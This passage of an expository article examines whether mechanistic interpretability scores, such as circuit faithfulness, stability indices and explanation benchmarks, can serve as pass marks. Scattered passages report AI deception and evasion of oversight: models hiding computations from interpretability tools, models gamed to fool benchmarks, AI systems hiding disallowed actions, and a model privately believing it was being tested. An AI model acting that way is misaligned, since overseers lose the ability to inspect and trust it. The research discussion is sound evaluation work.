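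The standard also affects how many circuits pass. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues first rewarded circuits only for choosing the right name, and the least similar pair had an index of 0.064. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every next token, the lowest index was 0.34. They suggest that the extra overlap comes from edges that preserve the output in general and have little to do with the task. The overlap could also mean that some circuits pass a weak test but would fail a stricter one.

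### Repeating the search on new data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured repeatability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by running EAP and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, verb agreement and greater-than. In the main test, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original dataset (*bootstrap resampling*) and repeated the whole search on each. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

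| What changed between searches | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The verb agreement task, where circuit error was high, had no paraphrases, so the last row probably looks better than it should. Resampling also changed the circuits much more than new datasets did, which is surprising because an average should vary about as much across resampled datasets as across new ones of the same size. The datasets may have differed in some other way.

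Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average. Using many prompts reduces this noise, but if 50 edges have nearly equal effects and the search can keep only 25, tiny errors determine which ones it keeps. Two random choices of 25 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33.

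Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In one of the Llama models, a different way of combining scores and replacing activations produced a greater-than circuit with an index of 0.086 against the most typical circuit. Given the sizes of the two circuits, they shared 3 of 35 edges. For IOI, one scoring method's circuit had an index of 0.071, which means it shared 1 of 14 edges.

The IOI circuits had an error of about 0.7, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits would disagree. The greater-than circuits had an error of about 0.2, so their disagreement matters more. On verb agreement, the same kinds of change gave indices of 0.53 to 1.00 but the error was about 0.75, so a search can repeatedly return much the same bad circuit.

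Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. Researchers would also have to report the circuit's size, because two random circuits that each keep 90% of the edges would pass with an index of about 0.82. Méloux and colleagues also point out that low stability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

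### Which variation is real

Better estimates of an activation's effect seem to make it more likely that the same circuit is found again. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces EAP-IG with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation between two prompts by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step between the prompts by the gradient at that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps and then stays constant, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation has raised the output by 4. CEAP gives 4, but EAP-IG gives 2. On four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, and their overlap across different samples of prompts was at least about as high and often higher.

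Variation between phrasings is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways. Paraphrasing did much less harm in tests by Méloux and colleagues, perhaps because they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit and left out verb agreement.

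Gao and colleagues' sparse models did not solve this problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap could therefore mean that more tasks share the same components, rather than that the model uses a single method for each task.

Faithfulness scores can differ enormously between prompts, but Wu and colleagues treat this variation as largely an artefact. As in the tests by Miller and colleagues, it comes from dividing by a very small number. For one prompt, a 31-edge circuit's error was 0.27 times the full model's preference, while a larger circuit's error was about 80 times that preference. These relative errors tended to be largest on prompts where the model's preference was weakest, although the absolute errors tended to be smaller there.

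Some of the difference between prompts is still real. When the model's preference is strong, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the contributions of the other edges change less. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the computation when the preference is weak.

### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap may not matter if different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and added a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

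In the largest model, circuits for the same frequency range had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits for different ranges. Yet circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own range and 86% on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. These results are good evidence that much of the difference between circuits comes from arbitrary choices during the search.

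Two other results from Bayat Makou and colleagues are weaker. They started with the edges common to all conditions and added edges that they call specific to one range. The added edges improved accuracy on other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range. But these additions closed the whole gap to the full circuit, and the researchers also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include many that several ranges share, which would help on all of those ranges.

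They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different ranges. The model's answer followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. That figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the model, where the vector may already contain the answer. If so, the swap would show that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but would be little evidence of how it found the answer.

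A control experiment makes the main result more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not lookup, and removing MLPs did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two tasks.

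Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule in these six models had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and adding edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. The Jaccard index alone would be a poor guide to whether two circuits use the same mechanism, since 0.211 isn't very far below the 0.366 for circuits in the largest Pythia model that seem to do the same thing.

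The copying task has only one rule, so it was a favourable case for finding one mechanism. A smaller replication on verb agreement also found that circuits worked well across frequency ranges, but it didn't repeat the swaps. Neither experiment shows that the two IOI circuits found by Chen and colleagues do the same thing. Their accuracy can't show whether they do, because both circuits are perfect on the same kind of prompt.

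Prompts on which GPT-2 makes mistakes would be more useful, such as some of the prompts where Wang and colleagues repeated the right name. If both circuits failed on the same prompts as the model, that would suggest that they share a computation. If one circuit kept answering correctly where the model and the other circuit failed, it would probably be following a different rule. Researchers could also remove the edges that only one circuit contains. If removing one circuit's set damaged the model on some prompts and removing the other's damaged it on different prompts, the model would have two mechanisms, as in the control experiment.

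The circuits for different templates need similar tests. The difference between them seems to matter in one example from Wu and colleagues, who took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs. The model favoured singular verbs instead.

### CircuitKIT's reliability index

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding, testing and using circuits. They used it to find circuits in six models on two tasks, repeating each search with three samples of data. The average Jaccard index for nodes was between 0.80 and 0.92. They report that their Llama circuits kept 70% of the nodes. Random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.54.

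In a comparison of search methods on IOI, one found a very faithful circuit whose 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads in the standard account. But 12 of those components were MLPs, which the standard account leaves out because Wang and colleagues kept every MLP intact, so the two circuits differ less than the zero overlap suggests.

CircuitKIT also has an optional *reliability index* for interventions based on a circuit, such as removing the model's least important components. The user repeats the search with different random seeds, makes the intervention each time and measures its effect $\Delta$. The index is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

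$$R_1 = \frac{\bar\rho + 1}{2}, \qquad R_3 = 1 - \frac{\text{SD}(\Delta)}{|\bar\Delta|}, \qquad \text{RI} = \frac{3}{1/R_1 + 1/R_2 + 1/R_3}$$

$R_1$ measures seed consistency using $\bar\rho$, the average rank correlation between the component scores from different searches. $R_2$ is the average size of the effect relative to a baseline, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. $R_3$ measures how little the effect varies, with negative values counted as 0.

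Suppose the component scores from three searches have an average correlation of 0.8, the searches lead to improvements of 4, 5 and 6 points, and $R_2 = 0.5$. Then $R_1 = 0.9$, $R_3 = 0.8$, and the index is 0.69. If the component scores were uncorrelated, $R_1$ would still be 0.5 and the index would fall only to 0.57. With a large and perfectly steady effect, searches with uncorrelated scores could reach an index of 0.75.

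Seth and colleagues trained only the 30% of a model's parameters that a method ranked highest. On average, this worked no better than training a random 30%. When the choice of components doesn't matter, an intervention could have a large, steady effect and a good reliability index even if the circuit contributed nothing. A comparison with random components would reveal the problem, but the index doesn't include one.

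The index also doesn't measure whether the circuit is faithful. It tests whether the circuit would be found again with new phrasings or different analysis settings only if the user varies these between searches. Seth and colleagues haven't yet measured the index on any circuit, because they ran their intervention studies with only one seed.

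## Using a number as a pass mark

A company might decide to rely on an explanation of its model only if a score is high enough. For example, it might accept any circuit with a faithfulness of at least 90%, which would include the verb agreement circuit. To conclude from this that people understand the behaviour well enough for some purpose, the company has to assume that:

- the score measures the property that matters for the decision;
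- another competent person would get about the same result;
- nobody got the result by optimising for the score;
- the tests covered the inputs and the parts of the model that matter;
- an explanation that only just passes makes errors that the company can tolerate.

Earlier results include a counterexample to each assumption.

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Right property | Features of random networks get good automated interpretability scores, so the score is little evidence of learned computation |
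| Same result for others | The IOI circuit's faithfulness changes greatly with the kind of ablation |
| No optimisation | Drori's search for small circuits found one for a nonsense task |
| Coverage | The verb agreement prompts can't show whether H3 copies the number of the subject or of the first noun |
| Tolerable error | A description that wrongly flags 0.5% of inactive tokens is usually wrong when it flags a token, if the feature is rare |

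Researchers have to agree on the explanation as well as the score, because two of them could both report perfect accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI) for circuits that share hardly any edges.

The last assumption is hard to check because a percentage can make a large error look small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) gives an example from SAEs. Researchers often replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and report how much the loss rises. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because improving a model that is already good takes far more computing power. Some researchers instead report the share of the loss "recovered" compared with setting the activations to zero. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstructions and 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss, although the altered model might predict text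 no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The tolerable error rate also depends on the use. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous requests will miss 100 out of 10,000, which may be acceptable for requests to write spam but not for requests for help with biological weapons.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A pass mark can weaken the connection between a score and the goal behind it, even if nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

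In *regressional Goodhart*, a high score is partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score $M$ as the true value $G$ plus random error, and consider a regulator who accepts everything that scores at least $c$. Suppose the true quality of a set of explanations and the error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that quality averages 0.6 and the error averages zero. With a pass mark of 0.8, about 8% of the explanations pass. Their average score is 0.86, but their average true quality is only 0.73, and fewer than one in five have a true quality of at least 0.8.

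The more candidates a researcher tests, the more will pass a threshold by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. Similarly, if a researcher searched 34 million SAE units for one that correlates with deception, using a threshold that an irrelevant unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, about 3,400 irrelevant units would pass.

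*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a score is reliable in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The MonoSemanticity score has a similar problem with units that are active on very few images. A nearly perfect score from two images is weaker evidence that a unit has a single meaning than a score of 0.6 from hundreds.

In *causal Goodhart*, someone changes the score, or something connected to it, without changing the goal in the same way. For example, someone can rescale an SAE to lower its sparsity penalty while just as many units stay active.

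*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different goals. A supplier whose circuit has to reach 90% could try several kinds of ablation and report the one with the best result, without lying about any of the measurements.

Measuring the score again on new data would show how much of it was luck, but this wouldn't help if the supplier had built the model to do well on that kind of test.

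### Raising a score without changing the predictions

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easy this can be. They studied methods that explain a text classifier by highlighting the words that mattered most. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's confidence in its answer for the whole text, $f(e)$ its confidence in the same answer when it sees only the highlighted words, and $f(x \setminus e)$ its confidence when it sees only the rest. Two standard scores are

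$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

These resemble the tests for circuits, in which researchers ablate either the circuit or everything outside it.

In one example, a classifier is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence, is 0.3. If the confidence had fallen to zero, comprehensiveness would have been 0.7, the maximum for this review.

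Text with words missing looks different from ordinary text, so Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish them. If it detected an ordinary review, they passed the review to the original classifier. If it detected a review without its highlighted words, they set the confidence in the original answer to zero. If it detected the highlighted words alone, they set the confidence to 100%.

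The predictions on ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random. The best real method scored 0.38 without the trick, so anyone going by this score would have preferred random highlighting with the trick. Sufficiency rose much less because it was already near its maximum.

A company that has to pass the test controls the model, and could train it to behave differently when parts are missing. A researcher studying someone else's model is unlikely to do this by accident. Hsia and colleagues didn't test circuits, but the same weakness seems likely there, since an ablated model is also in a state that never occurs in normal use.

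Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. For example, an explanation might highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. A reader learns nothing about the review from this, but a network can learn to infer the answer from it.

### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

An audit is worth little if a second auditor would reach a different conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits meet this standard, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took all the options from published implementations:

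- seven ways of scoring edges;
- seven kinds of ablation;
- four kinds of corrupted prompt;
- four evaluation metrics;
- three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size;
- two versions of the prompts;
- five random samples of prompts.

Only five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts, so there are 18,480 combinations. One way of scoring edges crashed on this task, which left Mahale with 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

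A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a company could put in a regulatory filing. The main version states whether the early, middle or late layers matter most, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale found that 73.2% of pairs disagreed. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where in the model the behaviour comes from.

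Agreeing on one setting wouldn't solve the problem. If all analysts used the same evaluation metric, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree, and fixing any other single setting would lower the disagreement rate by at most about three percentage points. The choice of random sample made almost no difference.

Circuit size explains much more. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate fell to 27.1%. Size also affects the comparison with random circuits, as the table shows.

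| Pairs compared | Disagreement, circuits from searches | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size, statement about layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal size, circuits found by searching agree more often than random circuits do, so the searches find something real about the model. Random circuits seem more consistent in the first row because any random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so all such circuits lead to the same statement.

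The 27.5% is an average of very different cases. Disagreement was between 34% and 58% at every size from 10 to 2,000 edges. It was zero at 5,000 and 10,000 edges because circuits that large include so much of the model.

The small circuits weaken the study. A third of the 7,561 circuits have only 10 edges. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across sizes, and guessing between two names would give 50%, so the smallest circuits apparently do little better than guessing. A competent analyst probably wouldn't submit one of them, which makes the 73.2% a poor estimate of how often two careful analysts would disagree. A more useful figure would be the rate among circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well and are still small enough to study.

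Mahale also considered whether the circuits might do the same thing with different edges, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance from their accuracies. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 overall and at most 0.047 at any size. This is weak evidence about mechanism for circuits that are close to guessing, but better evidence for the accurate ones, because two circuits with the same mechanism should tend to fail on the same prompts.

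### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible settings lead to it. If $\pi^*$ is the share for the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the tolerance, the statement is *filable* when

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale chose tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% before running the study, so the most common statement needed a share of 95%, 90% or 80% to pass, but its share was 41.1%. Even the simplest version, which has only two possible values, reached 72.9%.

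The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. The company has to list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It also has to report how many settings gave no circuit.

An 80% requirement is fairly lenient. If 80% of settings point to early layers and 20% to late layers, two analysts will disagree in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of cases. Any disagreement rate above 20% fails Mahale's separate test for instability, so a statement could be both filable and unstable. By the same arithmetic, a disagreement rate of 27.1% is compatible with about 84% of settings agreeing.

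A company could also pass by filing a vague statement. "The model uses several attention heads" would follow from nearly every circuit, so its share would be close to 100%. Listing fewer settings could have the same effect. The rule measures only whether analysts agree, and they could all agree on a statement that is false or useless.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned but not run a replication on Pythia-160m. All the settings come from one software library, which leaves out some defensible kinds of ablation. Mahale therefore calls the 73.2% rate a lower bound, but adding settings could also reduce it if the new ones tended to give the most common statement.

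### What laws and companies ask for

Mahale proposes these percentages, but the law does not require them. The study quotes three passages of the European Union's AI Act, as amended by August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that people need to interpret a system's outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of these passages contains a number or mentions circuits, so a provider could probably comply without mechanistic interpretability.

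In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues against requiring companies to run interpretability tests at this stage. He says it isn't even clear what such a law should require, and would instead have companies disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He writes that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hopes for something like a brain scan that would find tendencies to deceive or seek power, and strongly expects it to exist within five to ten years.

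"Reliably" and "most" would need definitions before anyone could check whether Anthropic had met the goal. The goal has an advantage over a monosemanticity score, because researchers can test detection directly. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. But success with planted flaws doesn't show what share of unknown flaws the same tools would find.

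Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that the field will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One reason for the doubt is that proving a model contains no circuit for deception is very hard. Researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to hide its computations from interpretability tools.

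Nanda has similar doubts about tests that use only a model's outputs, and recommends combining several imperfect methods. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, another misses 20%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 2%. If the second monitor misses everything the first one does, they miss 10%. When methods are combined, the overlap between an interpretability tool's errors and those of the other methods may matter more than whether the tool reaches a pass mark on its own.

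Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it might seem. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that nearly all of them can be detected in systems much more capable than people. A tool could meet Amodei's goal and still fall far short of 99.9%.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on the Google DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that they would work directly on safety problems and measure their progress on practical tasks. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

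Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide disallowed actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so they are more difficult to monitor from their outputs alone.

The change reduces the need for a general score, because an investigator can compare an explanation with other evidence about the same incident. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested but hadn't said so.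 They presented these findings as case studies and checked them with independent methods.

Those checks are important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which odd wording helps the second model rebuild the vector but misleads a person, much like the full stops and commas that defeated EVAL-X. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which suggests that such a code wasn't the main effect.

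### Benchmarks and qualitative research

Researchers also disagree about how much the field should use standard scores. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals, so they need room to explore without fixed metrics or benchmarks. A benchmark chosen too early could lead people to keep refining old ideas because those are the ones it measures.

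Chris Potts, a co-author of AxBench, accepts that this danger is real but worries more about a field without benchmarks. In such a field, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while others struggle to get any. With a benchmark, someone with an unusual idea can answer doubts by scoring well. Potts, who began in linguistics, points to Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which is still called a "program" after more than 30 years of intensive study. Potts also thinks building a benchmark takes few resources, since AxBench took only a few months and little money. If a benchmark becomes outdated, researchers can make another.

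Potts has the stronger case when methods compete to do the same job. AxBench showed that simple methods beat SAEs at steering towards the benchmark's concepts, a result people could easily have missed by looking at well-chosen examples. But researchers often learn what a benchmark should measure from qualitative work. For example, Wang and colleagues' close study of the IOI circuit showed that tests have to allow for backup heads.

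Neither argument supports a pass mark. A benchmark can be useful if better methods tend to score higher, even if nobody knows what a score of 0.8 means. To use 0.8 as a pass mark, people have to know what errors an explanation with that score will make. Even a ranking can be misleading when the score rewards something other than the goal, as the MIB leaderboard shows.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared guidelines for checking interpretability studies. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and where guidelines can develop from what works.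 They would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when one fails, people can see which claims it puts in doubt.

Their first guidelines are fairly basic, such as testing a method on random models, using randomly chosen examples and reporting negative results. They don't want the guidelines to become a definitive test of quality, because passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". They partly followed a biology standard that specifies what researchers must report about certain genetic experiments. While researchers still disagree about what the scores mean, a reporting standard seems more suitable than a pass mark, because readers can judge the same evidence according to their own purposes.

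### What to report with a score

A useful report begins with the claim and the decision that depends on it. "H3 affects the choice of verb" needs much less evidence than "the model will choose the right verb in legal documents". The report should then define the score precisely enough for someone else to compute it. For a circuit, the definition should include what counts as a node and an edge, what replaces the ablated activations, which prompts the researchers used and how they averaged the results.

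Readers also need to know how the researchers found the explanation. If they tried 200 settings and kept the best, they should say so and measure the score again on data not used in the choice. They should also report how many searches found nothing, as Mahale did, and whether any training process optimised the score or something close to it.

A score used as a pass mark needs a baseline, such as scores from a random network for a feature, or from random circuits of the same size for a circuit. It also needs a range that covers other reasonable settings and different samples of data. An average should be reported with the worst cases, because a rare failure may be the one that matters.

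At least one test should be able to show that an explanation is wrong even when its score is high. Gao and colleagues ran such a test when they used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. Anyone who sets a cut-off should state what errors they expect just above it and why those errors are acceptable for the decision.

For the verb agreement circuit, a short report might read as follows (all the test results are invented, apart from the 90%):

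The circuit has five of the model's 26 edges, counting one input for each attention head. On 500 new prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", it reproduces 90% of the model's average logit gap when average activations replace everything else, and 74% to 96% with three other kinds of ablation. The average error on a single prompt is 0.7, compared with an average gap of 4.0. None of the other 65,779 circuits with five edges reproduces more than 60%. On 200 prompts like "Beside the keys, the cabinet", the circuit chooses the same verb as the model only 55% of the time. It therefore doesn't adequately explain how the model finds the subject of a sentence.
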